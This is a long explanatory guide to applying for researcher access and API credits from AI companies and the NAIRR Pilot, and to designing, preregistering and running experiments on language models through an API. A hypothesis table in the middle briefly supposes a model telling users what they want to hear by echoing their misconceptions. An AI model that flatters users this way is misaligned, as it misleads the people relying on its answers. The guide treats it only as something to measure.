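# Research Proposals for External Access to AI Models

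## What external access is and what applicants are asked to write

External access is the use of a company's AI model, or of data about that model, by people who do not work for the company. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text in reply to text; the best known are those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies run their most capable models on servers they control and do not release the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. They say this helps prevent misuse. AI researchers have replied that it also hampers independent checks on how models behave, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

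Someone outside the company who wants to know how often a model gives wrong medical advice, or what office workers use it for, depends on the channels the company has opened. Any paying customer can use some of these channels. Others require a written proposal first, which may be a few boxes in an online form or a three-page document with a detailed budget.

### Reaching a model through an API

Researchers usually get access through an application programming interface, or API. A program on the researcher's computer sends the company's servers a request containing the model's name and the input text, often with instructions about the role the model should play and a limit on the length of the reply. The servers run the model and send back its output. An API suits experiments far better than a chat window because a short script can send thousands of requests, change one word between them and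 store every reply.

Companies charge for API use by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one, with separate prices for input and output. API credits are a prepaid balance that covers these charges. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) uses example prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At those prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs one cent, so $1,000 pays for 100,000 such exchanges. If each answer runs to 20,000 tokens, which can happen with models that write out long reasoning before they answer, $1,000 pays for about 3,300 exchanges.

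The public uses ChatGPT, which is a deployed system, meaning a model together with the instructions, filters and tools OpenAI has added around it. The instructions, which users normally do not see, may set the tone of the replies or rule out certain subjects. A filter may block a reply before it reaches the screen, and a search tool may supply the model with fresh web pages. A researcher using the API writes most of this layer herself or leaves it out, although OpenAI can still apply its own filters.

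Results obtained through a model's API may not hold for products built on that model. Suppose a researcher finds, through the API, that a model gives the wrong date for a historical event in 8% of replies. The rate in ChatGPT might be lower because ChatGPT can look the date up, but the researcher can't tell from the API data alone. Other firms also build systems on the same models, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, each with its own instructions. A proposal therefore has to state which system the results are supposed to describe.

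The proposal also has to state which version of the model the study will use. Companies revise their models, sometimes without changing the name, so a two-month study that uses a general name such as "the latest model" may end on a different model from the one it began with. Using a model snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version, avoids this problem until the company retires it. After that, nobody can repeat the study on the same model without special permission.

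### What needs an application and what does not

Much research needs no proposal. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), anyone can open an account and use the Claude models through the API straight away, and people waiting for a decision on free credits can buy credits in the meantime. OpenAI sells API access in much the same way. Researchers who apply for credits are therefore asking for a subsidy, and those who are turned down can still run the study if they can pay for it. However, Anthropic does not provide API access in countries where it does not offer Claude, and OpenAI accepts applications only from countries its API supports.

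Other kinds of access are not generally available. In special cases, Anthropic will reopen certain retired models at the standard price to users who fill in a separate form, which is useful mainly for replicating earlier work. Outsiders can get usage data, meaning records of what people do with a deployed system, only if the company agrees to a collaboration. The same is true of most deeper access, such as access to internal records or unreleased models. Anthropic reserves its nonpublic models for what it describes as a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships, and its credit programme does not provide access to these models.

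An applicant should first establish what the study would lack without the grant. A survey of a public model's answers may lack a few hundred dollars, while a study of how accountants use ChatGPT at work could lack the data it needs.

### The wording of the forms

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application*, as it stood in March 2025, contains the most compact statement of what a proposal should include. Applicants had to choose a research area, then describe the type of work they planned and their approach, including their "proposed research question(s), hypotheses if applicable, brief research design". They also had to explain "how the API will support your work".

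Applicants put all of this in a single answer. The words "if applicable" leave room for studies that make no prediction. For example, a team that wants to count how often a model refuses harmless medical questions in Swahili is estimating a quantity and would gain nothing by inventing a hypothesis. The last item is the model's role in the study. The model may be the subject of the study or an instrument, for example when researchers have it sort 50,000 newspaper articles by topic.

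The remaining fields were practical ones:

- the models for which the applicant wanted access, and their type
- the expected timeline, with three months and six months as examples
- the expected budget
- whether there was a sole investigator, and otherwise how many people needed technical access
- past research by the applicant that OpenAI should read, if there was any

OpenAI now describes the application more briefly. As of June 2026, its public page, *Researcher Access Program application*, lists two things the company will ask about: the applicant's research question and how they plan to use its products to research it. The page no longer mentions hypotheses or research design. OpenAI may still want them, since applicants fill in the form itself on SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside service that requires an account. An applicant who has prepared the question, the hypothesis (or a reason for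 not having one), the design and the role of the API can answer either version. Anthropic's public description is even shorter, and says that its form covers the team and the research topic.

OpenAI asks for much more from people who seek usage data. It runs a separate scheme for them, the Economic Research Exchange, which covers research on the economic impacts of AI. Applicants are asked for a proposal of up to three pages, excluding references and appendices, that sets out the research question, the motivation, the "empirical strategy", the expected contribution and the fit with the scheme. "Empirical strategy" is an economist's term for the plan to answer the question using particular data and comparisons.

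In another field, applicants have to say how fine-grained the data must be and what the unit of analysis is, for instance a user, a conversation or an occupation. They also have to say whether they would link OpenAI's records to outside data, such as payroll records, and how the design would protect privacy. OpenAI also asks for the name of the person who would do the hands-on analysis, and that person may face a technical screening.

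The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot has a different purpose again. It is a partnership of federal agencies and private firms, under the coordination of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), that gives researchers computing time, data and model credits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both among the firms that supply it, as Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, record. They warn that the document "is not a typical research proposal" and count the language of grant applications among the common mistakes. What the Pilot wants is a request for resources from a team that could start at once. The description has a fixed outline:

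1. the scientific or technical goal, with its methodological basis, the timetable and a plan for publication (a little over a page)
2. an estimate of computing, storage and other resources (about a page)
3. the support that the team needs, and any legal restrictions on its data or code
4. the team and its readiness to begin

The Pilot's advice is most specific about the estimate. Applicants should derive the quantity from a test or from earlier work and show each step of the calculation. Michael and Middelkoop give an example they consider excellent, a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits from a team that wanted to add a language model to a data portal with about a million users a month. Based on a trial and its usage history, the team expected 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. At the prices above, the input costs $250 and the output $1,125, for a total of $1,375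 a month or $16,500 a year. The example gives the monthly total as $1,335. The error is small, but Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants in the same slides that reviewers will in effect mark the request like a maths problem.

### Four programmes compared

The terms below are those that the organisers published during 2026.

| Programme | What the researcher gets | Cap | Eligible topics | Length of proposal | Review calendar |
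|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | API credits for any publicly available OpenAI model, valid for 12 months | $1,000 | Responsible deployment, reduction of risks, societal impact of AI | Online form; no published page limit | Quarterly: March, June, September, December |
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program | API credits for the standard Claude models | $1,000; more in rare cases | AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) | Online form; no published page limit | First Monday of each month |
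| OpenAI: Economic Research Exchange | Collaboration with OpenAI, which may include approved usage data | None published | Economic impacts of AI | Three pages at most, plus references and appendices | None published |
| Dahan and colleagues: NAIRR Pilot | Computing time, model credits, data and tools, for up to 12 months | No general cap published; fixed limits for start-up projects | AI methods and their use in science, within published focus areas | Three pages at most; start-up projects need a form and an optional single page | Roughly monthly, with a soft deadline on the 15th; about two weeks for start-up projects |

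Eligibility rules also differ between programmes. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants for credits to have an active affiliation with an academic institution or another research organisation, or to work for a nonprofit that conducts research. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with little funding to apply. Anthropic publishes no affiliation requirement for its credits. For the Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI lists "independent" as a possible affiliation. The NAIRR Pilot accepts only people who work through an eligible organisation in the United States and apply from an institutional email address, although most of its resources are open to non-citizens.

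OpenAI publishes two lists of topics, and they differ. The public page of June 2026 names eight areas, including economic impacts, human-AI interaction and work with images, audio or video. The application portal, as of August 2026, omits those three and lists interpretability, robustness and interdisciplinary research instead. OpenAI says on the portal that the questions under each heading are only illustrations and that it welcomes others, so applicants have little reason to drop a subject that appears on only one list. Interpretability is still an odd topic to include, because one of the sample questions is how models work "mechanistically", but the credits cover only public models through the API, which can't support a study that has to inspect a model's internal workings.

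The calendars also affect the design. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in early July has just missed the June review and must wait for the September one. If she succeeds, the credits arrive four to six weeks later, in October or November, though the portal says up to four weeks. She then has a year to use them. OpenAI does not extend credits, top them up or move them to another university if she changes jobs, but she can apply again and report her progress. It also limits how many requests an account can send in a given time, and she may have to ask separately for a higher limit.

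Published timings for the NAIRR Pilot differ. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals on the website of a participating laboratory, gives the end of the month as the decision date for requests that arrive by the 15th. Dahan and colleagues say that applicants are notified within three months and that setup then takes one to three weeks. It is safer to plan around the longer figure. A team without test results can begin with a start-up project of up to three months on a single resource and use what it learns to support a full request.

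The NAIRR Pilot has changed most since its launch. In its first call, in 2024, it emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI and expected projects to finish within six months. By January 2026 projects could last twelve months, and the focus areas had widened to include scientific discovery, automation, simulation and open-source tools. Safety was no longer listed by name, and the closest focus area was work that improves "AI interpretability, security and trust". In September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting institution, with $35 million over five years, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work, which includes a single national portal for applicants. NSF announced no new proposal rules at the time, but the move to a new portal is a good reason to check the instructions again before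 writing.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that terms of this kind help decide who gets to test AI systems at all. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and recorded who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind each one. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluators' own resource for as long as it ran, but counted credits from a provider as partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Teams that designed an evaluation without controlling those resources never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the framework's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and continue the work. Still, it describes fairly well the position of a researcher whose whole study depends on $1,000 of credits that expire after a year.

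### Programmes that offer AI as a scientific tool

Some of the largest offers to academics have little to do with studying AI. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of ChatGPT in their own work. The company first planned for 100,000 researchers, but in November its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the figure to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants, awarded first come, first served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the recipient must be a faculty member or a postdoctoral researcher with a publication from the past three years in an eligible field. The eligible fields range from biology to physics and include computer science, but no social science.

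The application is correspondingly simple. At the launch, applicants verified their affiliation, submitted a research paper and briefly described how they meant to use ChatGPT, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. They did not have to supply a hypothesis about the model. OpenAI then chose the first group by lottery among the eligible applicants, according to an update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). A better research design does not improve an applicant's chances in a lottery or a queue.

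A computer scientist who wants to study AI could qualify for one of these grants but find it of limited use. The grant doesn't include API credits, so she would have to collect replies through the ChatGPT workspace instead of sending thousands of controlled requests from a script. OpenAI also reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT and to publish aggregate results that don't identify anyone.

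Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives API credits, which makes it easier to confuse with the schemes in the table. It focuses on biology and the life sciences, and applicants must belong to a research institution. Anthropic selects them for their contributions to science, the project's potential impact and how much AI could speed it up. A virologist who wants Claude to help analyse genetic data fits this programme and has to explain how her research would benefit. If she wants to measure how often Claude misreads genetic data, she is studying the model, and the External Researcher Access Program is probably the better place to apply, provided that Anthropic regards the question as one of safety or alignment.

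## From a topic to a research question and a testable hypothesis

The topic list of OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* includes robustness, which covers typing errors and different phrasings of the same idea, and fairness, which covers how models could treat people more fairly in particular settings. A research group could spend years on either topic. An applicant with $1,000 of credits has to narrow such a topic to one question, and doing so is much of the work of writing a proposal.

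### Naming the parts of the question

Suppose an applicant starts with the question "Is the model biased?" Bias could refer to politics, race, dialect or many other things. She cares about pay, because people ask chatbots what salary to request. She narrows the topic in five steps.

1. **System and snapshot.** She will test one dated snapshot through the API, with no added instructions. Her results will therefore describe that model and not ChatGPT.
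2. **Task.** The model advises someone with a job offer on what salary to ask for.
3. **Population of inputs.** This is the full set of inputs the result should cover, which is larger than the set she will send. She chooses questions from people with five years' experience in any occupation in the official UK classification, and draws 200 occupations at random.
4. **Comparison.** Each question goes to the model in two versions that differ in a single word: "I am a woman" or "I am a man".
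5. **Outcome.** She records the annual salary the model recommends, in pounds. If it gives a range, she takes the midpoint.

She now asks whether this snapshot recommends lower salaries to women than to men who describe the same job and experience. Readers can disagree with any of the five choices, which they couldn't do with the original topic.

### The estimand

Even this question leaves room for several answers. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the systems, tasks and comparison it refers to. For each occupation, let *w* be the average figure the model recommends to the woman over repeated runs and *m* the average for the man. The applicant could define her estimand as the mean, across all occupations, of the percentage difference 100 × (*w* − *m*) / *m*.

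She still has to choose the weights. Suppose the model recommends £38,000 to nurses of both sexes, but £57,000 to a female software developer and £60,000 to a male one. The differences are 0% and −5%. If both occupations count equally, the mean is −2.5%. If nurses are four times as numerous and she weights by the number of workers, it is −1%. Equal weighting describes the model's behaviour across kinds of job, while weighting by workers comes closer to what a typical worker would encounter. Positive and negative differences can also cancel out in an average, so an applicant concerned about unequal treatment in either direction might prefer to average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs.

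Researchers also need a rule for handling missing answers. If the model declines to name a figure more often when the user is a woman, dropping those replies removes part of the effect. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) advise researchers to write the outcome as a formula over valid outputs and to define "valid" beforehand.

The choice of outcome can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to predict how often people would share a social media post. When the researchers predicted whether a post would reach ten shares, accuracy was close to 100%, mainly because very few posts ever do. When they predicted the number of shares, the same approach explained about 35% of the variation. They could therefore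 have chosen a measure to support either the conclusion that such posts are predictable or the conclusion that they are not.

### Whether the outcome stands for the thing of interest

An outcome has construct validity if it measures what the researcher wants to know about. *Intelligence* is the usual example in AI. If a test has high construct validity as a measure of intelligence, a model that scores well is in some sense intelligent; otherwise the score may be irrelevant or misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

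The prompts in the salary study state the user's sex, which people seldom do when they ask about pay, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversations. Names would be a more natural signal, but they also suggest age and social class. The study would also fail to detect a model that recommends the same salary to everyone but tells women to ask for it more timidly. The applicant could score the tone of the advice as a second outcome, or keep the single measure and limit her claims to recommended salaries.

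Construct validity can also fail when the model is the measuring instrument. Thomas and colleagues asked 20 models to sort 100 scientific peer reviews into human-written and AI-generated. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct AI-generated count was presumably zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-generated when given them one at a time, but 13 when given them in batches of ten. A researcher who used only the batched version on recent reviews might have reported a rate of AI-generated reviews that was largely an effect of the batching.

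### Turning the question into a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a statement about what the data will show, precise enough that the data could contradict it. "The model may treat women differently" is not a hypothesis, because no result could contradict it. The applicant first adds a direction by stating that the model recommends lower salaries to women. She then adds the smallest effect worth caring about, which she has to justify from the subject rather than the statistics. She chooses 2% because that is £800 a year on a salary of £40,000. Her hypothesis is that the mean difference is −2% or lower.

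She can now say which results would count against her hypothesis. Her analysis will produce a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. If the whole interval lies below −2%, such as from −5% to −3%, the result supports her hypothesis. An interval from −1.2% to +0.4% contradicts it, because any gap is smaller than she predicted. An interval from −4% to −1% is inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of −2%, even though it would be statistically significant in a conventional test because it excludes zero. Whether the interval will be narrow enough to test the hypothesis depends on the sample size, which is part of the experimental design.

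A bolder prediction also provides better evidence when it succeeds. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail. The paper gives a predicted range for the size of an effect as an example of a claim specific enough for such a test.

The pairs below, also invented, show the same repair on three common subjects. "S" stands for a named snapshot.

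| Subject | Weak hypothesis | Repaired hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The model is sensitive to wording. | On yes-or-no questions about UK consumer rights, S changes its answer at least 5 percentage points more often between two wordings of a question than between two runs of the same wording. |
| Users' mistaken beliefs | The model tells users what they want to hear. | On questions about common misconceptions, S answers correctly at least 10 points less often when users present the misconception as their own belief than when they attribute it to a stranger. |
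| Languages | The model is worse in Swahili. | On primary-school arithmetic problems, S answers correctly at least 5 points less often in Swahili than in English, using translations that bilingual teachers have checked. |

The revised hypotheses improve on the originals mainly by adding a comparison. Models often give different answers to the same question, so a researcher who counted only the changes between wordings would attribute random variation to the wording. In the second row, a user's mistaken belief might lead the model to a wrong answer simply because that answer appears in the text. Attributing the belief to a stranger keeps the wrong answer in the text but removes the user's stake in it. In the third row, a poor translation could make a problem harder regardless of how well the model knows Swahili. In each case, an interval entirely below the stated margin would contradict the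 hypothesis.

### Studies that need no hypothesis

Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, while exploratory research looks for patterns and may produce hypotheses. Much good research on AI models is exploratory. Some is descriptive, like the earlier example of counting refusals in Swahili. In qualitative work, researchers may read a few hundred conversations closely and develop categories as they go. Others search for failures nobody has thought of yet.

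A proposal for such work still has to let a reviewer see where the study begins and ends. Suppose a team wants to know what goes wrong when a model summarises residential leases. In place of a hypothesis, it could state:

- **Scope:** English-language leases of up to ten pages, one snapshot, and errors in the summary only.
- **Sampling plan:** 300 leases drawn at random from a public archive, plus 100 that the team picks because they contain unusual clauses.
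- **Stopping rule:** the team stops after all 400 leases, or earlier if the credits run out, and does not stop because it has found something striking.
- **Standard for reporting a finding:** an error counts if it recurs in at least three of five fresh runs and a second reader agrees that it would mislead a tenant.

The sampling plan determines what the team can conclude. The team can estimate how common an error is from the 300 random leases but not from the 100 it picked. If none of the 300 shows a certain error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

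The team may also notice that the model tends to leave out break clauses, which let a tenant end a lease early. This gives them a new hypothesis, but they can't test it on the same leases where they noticed the pattern. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends reporting such a discovery as exploratory and, if it seems important enough, running a separate confirmatory study.

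### Preregistration and registered reports

Readers usually can't tell whether a researcher predicted a result or found it first and wrote the prediction afterwards. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. The practice comes from clinical trials. Researchers in other fields mostly use free websites such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted, which timestamp each plan.

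Stating a testable hypothesis in advance guards against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. API experiments make this unusually easy. Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with a test of anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, the opposite of anchoring, to above 1.0. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between the models, but a researcher free to choose among the versions after seeing the results could have published almost any conclusion.

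Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers specify the exact model identifier, the settings that control randomness and response length, the full text of every prompt, the retry limit, and how they will handle refusals. Researchers also name a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the hypothesis, along with the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If another model will grade the answers, its version and instructions belong in the plan too. Researchers who run a study in stages can register conditional rules, such as using harder items if the model scores above 90% in the pilot.

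In the template, the researcher also reports how many prompts they tried in the pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is legitimate, but the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern, so readers need to know about the other fourteen.

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, have objected that preregistration has little purpose when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense no longer limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. She seems right about that danger, but preregistration seems a weaker safeguard than she suggests. A dishonest researcher can also cheaply run the whole study before registering it, and disclosure of pilot work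 depends on the researcher's honesty.

For a registered report, the researcher also submits the question, method and analysis plan to a journal before collecting data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome, as *How can we make sound replication decisions?* explains. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for adopting the format in research on language technology. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that some writers take preregistration to include peer review and others do not. Posting a plan takes an afternoon, but peer review of one can take months, so a researcher whose API credits expire after a year should ideally finish the review before the credits arrive.

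### Evidence that preregistration reduces selective reporting

Psychology has the most evidence, and it is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises three earlier comparisons, each of which found fewer positive results (those that support the hypothesis) in preregistered work. In the comparison with the widest gap, 44% of registered reports had a positive result, against 96% of ordinary papers.

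The team then ran its own comparison, which excluded registered reports. It matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year, and predicted that the preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors. None of these predictions held. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more included a calculation of the sample size they needed. Vaccaro cites this study as part of the evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but the study found neither.

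One explanation is that many plans are too vague to constrain researchers, which *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes as a continuing problem. Another is that registered reports get different results because reviewers assess the plan and the journal promises publication, so researchers have little reason to hide a failed prediction. None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to a format, so people may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. That could account for some of the gap between 44% and 96%, though probably not most of it.

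There is evidence against the common worry that fixed plans produce dull research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

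There is much less evidence about preregistration in machine learning. Hofman and colleagues tried a two-part preregistration form with six doctoral students, who had to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. The students completed one part before building a model and the other before testing it on unseen data. Several needed reminders that the first part called for decisions, not a list of options. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test, three described steps that would reuse the test data, which inflates later scores. The trial shows how people misunderstand preregistration, but with six students and no comparison group, it can't show how much preregistration helps. The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but nobody seems to have compared their papers with ordinary ones.

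### When models change faster than plans

A researcher may register a plan in June, receive credits in October and learn in November that the company is retiring the model snapshot. Critics can fairly question how useful a fixed plan is in a field that changes this quickly.

Researchers may usually change a plan as long as they disclose the change. Deviations are very common even in clinical trials with detailed plans, according to *How can we make sound replication decisions?* A time stamp lets any reader compare the plan with the paper, as *Practical routes to preregistration* notes. The salary researcher could also decide in advance what to do if the company retires the snapshot during her study, which is the most likely problem. If she had less than half her data by then, she would start again on the snapshot's successor. Otherwise, she would report what she had.

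*Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI models, provides an example of such a log. Its list of deviations includes the data extraction procedure, for which the plan had named the model gpt-5.4-mini, and a table of release dates that gained new models after registration. It also names several planned analyses that the paper does not report. Readers therefore know that these results are missing but not what they were, so a change can still do harm even when it is logged. The register of smaller deviations is available only on request.

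Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register the method. Frequent releases make this approach practical. Over the ten months that Thomas and colleagues studied, the average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

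To test the idea, the researchers looked for setups that produced a false result on one model and checked whether the next model repeated it. The false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases in the peer-review task described earlier, and in 32 of 44 cases in a second task, where models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the original results may have been luck, which would not have lasted in any fresh test. The researchers counted a false result whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, and a model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. They acknowledge that statistical significance would have required 59%, and say they set the lower threshold to detect small shifts.

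The method suits studies that use a model as an instrument, for example to sort reviews or diaries. It fits the salary study badly because her estimand is defined for a particular model snapshot, and testing the next model would answer a different question.

### Primary outcomes and null results in safety research

A null result is one in which the expected effect does not appear. Safety researchers have a special reason to report null results, since they often want to claim that a model does not do something harmful, and readers can judge that claim only if they can see all the attempts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles on which reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2. The second principle partly covers selective reporting. For full marks, researchers must report failures and null results with the successes, give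 enough detail for others to challenge them, and specify the primary outcomes in advance.

The detailed scoring guide is more lenient than the summary because it also accepts "a clear post-hoc rationale for reported metrics", meaning a justification written after the results are in. Such a justification is usually easy to find, so an applicant who wants the commitment to be meaningful should follow the summary's stricter standard.

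Navaie matches researchers' duties to the claims they make. Researchers doing exploratory work have to label their conjectures, keep a short record of what remains uncertain and disclose conflicts of interest. Research that others will use to set their agenda needs a preregistration or an analysis plan, full reporting, including null results, and the materials for a replication. Researchers who claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk, or that a system is fit for release, have stricter duties, such as independent checks.

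In a trial of the scoring, all eight influential papers that Navaie examined received zero on the second principle, which also covers conflicts of interest and the correction of errors. In a separate pilot, one of ten papers met the standard for complete reporting. Both samples are small, and Navaie did most of the scoring, with a second reader for three of the eight papers. It is still unknown whether papers that score well are more reliable, and Navaie calls the code a proposal and not a validated intervention.

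OpenAI's page for credit applicants does not ask for preregistration, though Vaccaro would like funders to require it. An applicant can still offer it in two sentences. The salary researcher would name the mean percentage difference as her primary outcome and commit to publishing the result even if the model gives men and women the same advice.

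## Experiments run through an API

The salary study uses the most common design in research on public models. The researcher sends a model two inputs that differ in one respect, then compares the replies.

Models suit this design better than people do. A careers adviser who has just suggested a figure to a woman may remember it when a man asks the same question, so psychologists often show each version to a different group and need many participants to average out differences between the groups. An API handles each request separately, so a model's earlier replies don't influence later ones unless the researcher includes them in the input. She can send both versions to the same snapshot as many times as her credits allow. If the average recommendations differ by more than chance would explain, the word she changed caused the difference.

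Her experiment measures the causal effect of the input on this snapshot's output. She would need other evidence to claim that women who consult a chatbot end up asking for less, since they may ignore the advice. The result also doesn't extend to ChatGPT or to later models. More generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested.

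### Items, pairs and controls

An item is the content that both versions share. In the salary study, each item is a question about one occupation, written by the researcher. Other researchers take items from a published benchmark, which saves work but carries a risk of contamination, meaning that the items were in the model's training data. In a paired study, contamination can affect only one condition. If a researcher compares benchmark questions with her own paraphrases of them, the model may do better on the originals because it has memorised them, and she would mistake this for sensitivity to wording.

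Extra conditions help to interpret a difference. A third version of each salary question, with no mention of sex, would show whether the model lowers its figure for women or raises it for men. A placebo pair, such as "I am left-handed" and "I am right-handed", shows how much an irrelevant detail changes the recommendations. The researcher also needs a pair that ought to produce a gap, such as five years' experience and fifteen. If those two figures are the same, the most likely explanation is a bug in her code.

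It is safer to write five sentence patterns for the 200 questions and assign them to the occupations at random, using the same pattern for both versions of a question. With only one pattern, the result might depend on a quirk of that sentence. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends varied items for much the same reason. The Network links government bodies that test AI in nine countries and the European Union.

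The researcher should send her requests in random order, with the two versions of each question close together in time. Suppose she sent all the women's questions in June and all the men's in July, and the company changed something in between that raised every recommendation by 3%. She would find a gap of about 3% that had nothing to do with sex. Order also matters within a prompt, so if the model has to choose between two job candidates, half the prompts should list the woman first and half the man.

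### Settings, snapshots and dates

Small technical choices can change a score by more than the effect under study. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, found this in its first joint exercise, when American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama 3.1 405B the same test of school maths problems. Singapore's team reported 89.9% correct and the American team 96.4%. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams traced the gap to the limit on reply length and the code that extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The salary study has the same risk, because a program has to read "£45k", "£45,000" and "between £42,000 and £48,000" correctly.

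The teams' prompts also differed. On a reading comprehension test, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, which told it to reason step by step and refined the instructions. It scored 77.5 for Singapore's team and 73.3 for the British team, both of which used basic instructions. Because the teams varied several things at once, nobody can say how much each affected the scores. In the more recent peer-review task, batching the reviews also changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

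The Network's later guidance requires the same scoring rules throughout, but lets evaluators adapt prompts to each model when they want to measure its best performance. The salary researcher is not measuring best performance, so she should hold everything constant except the word under study.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. Researchers sometimes set it to zero to remove random variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the model at temperature zero is what they want to study, because the change can also alter the quantity they are measuring. Imagine a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to one. Its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it always answers correctly a question it used to get right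 60% of the time, and the average rises to 75%.

Temperature affects some models more than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models at different temperatures on hacking puzzles. The models worked as AI agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out tasks. One model did worse at high temperatures, while the other's performance hardly changed.

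A dated snapshot is the main protection against drift, a change in a model's behaviour under the same name. Answers can still vary with the computers that run the model and with quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. An outside researcher can't observe either at a company such as OpenAI, but she can log the date and time of each request, the model name that the API returns, the settings, and the full text of the prompt and reply. She can also send the same fifty reference questions at the start of the experiment, every week and at the end. If the answers shift by more than they do between two runs on the same day, something has probably changed.

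Interleaving the two conditions protects the comparison even when this happens, because the change affects both. The estimate is then an average over two slightly different systems, but she can use the log to report results from before and after the change separately.

### The precision of a paired comparison

Suppose the researcher finds an average gap of −3%. A different set of 200 occupations would have given a somewhat different figure, and so would rerunning the experiment on the same ones. The standard error measures how much estimates typically vary from one such study to the next. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

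Each item has a true difference between the conditions, which is what she would find by averaging an unlimited number of replies to each version. These true differences vary from one occupation to another, and *B* is their variance between items. In practice she has only *k* replies to each version. A single reply to the woman's version minus a single reply to the man's scatters around the item's true difference with an average variance of *W*, the variance within items. Averaging *k* such differences reduces it to *W*/*k*. The difference she observes for a randomly drawn item therefore has variance *B* + *W*/*k*. Averaging over *n* independent items divides this by *n*, and the standard error is the square root:

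SE = √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

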